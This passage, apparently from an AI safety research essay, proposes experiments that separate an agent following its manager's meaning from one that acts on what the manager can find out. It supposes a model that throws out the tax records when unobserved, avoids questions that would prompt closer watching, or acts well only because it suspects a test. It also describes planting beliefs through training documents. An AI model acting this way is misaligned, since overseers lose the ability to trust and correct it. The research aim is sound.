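| Strict, can never find out | Nothing | Either question | Throws the boxes out |
| Hasty, sees everything | "Would you object?" | "What did you mean?" | Throws the boxes out |
| Hasty, can never find out | Nothing | "What did you mean?" | Throws the boxes out |

Once the agent scored on meaning hears that the manager meant to keep the boxes, it uses the garage in every row. The two agents can differ unless the manager is strict and sees everything, and much ordinary use of AI assistants is probably closest to that case.

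The last column requires the model to receive an answer whether or not it asks for one. Researchers could use Gulati and colleagues' method and have the manager volunteer the information partway through half of the runs, for example by mentioning that the tax records need to stay. They could then measure whether the model heeds the answer separately from whether it asks.

A model might also ask out of habit. It would then ask about as often whether or not the manager can find out, which could make it look like the agent scored on meaning. To tell them apart, the researchers could include instructions that leave nothing unclear about what to do with the boxes. The agent scored on meaning would have nothing to ask, but a model that asks out of habit might well ask anyway. *CLEAT* makes a similar comparison when it measures whether a model is right to ask.

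In some runs, the model could look up the manager's answer in a private record before deciding whether to ask. If it still asked for permission after reading that the manager wouldn't object, it would presumably be asking for something other than information, perhaps formal authorization, which is a good reason to ask, or the goodwill that comes from having asked. It would be more worrying if the model read the record but avoided asking whenever a question would make the manager watch more closely.

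The manager's absence would have to change only what the manager can find out. If a model learns that nobody will ever check the storeroom, it might conclude that nobody cares about it, much as the models in Højmark and colleagues' early trials took one authority's preference as evidence of the others'. The researchers should therefore make the manager's wishes equally clear in every version. They would also have to make this the model's last job for the manager, since an agent that hopes for more work has a reason to please the manager.

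Existing studies have done parts of this. Højmark and colleagues made acceptance and intention diverge and controlled the model's beliefs about both. Gulati and colleagues recorded when models asked and supplied answers to models that couldn't ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied whether the user could correct a mistake, and Ji and colleagues varied how much damage a mistake would do. None of these experiments both varied whether the overseer could find out and recorded which question the model asked and whether it obeyed the answer.

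The hardest part would be getting the model to believe the setup. A model that suspected a test might ask what was meant, use the garage and behave well in every condition, whatever it cared about. Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about graders by training on documents. Using the same technique with documents that describe the manager's absence should work better than announcing the absence in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues aren't sure the technique will keep working, because more capable models may notice that somebody has altered their beliefs.

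Good behaviour in this test would therefore be weaker evidence than bad behaviour. If a model kept the tax records when the manager could check and threw them out when the manager couldn't, carelessness would be a poor explanation, because a careless model should lose them about as often either way.
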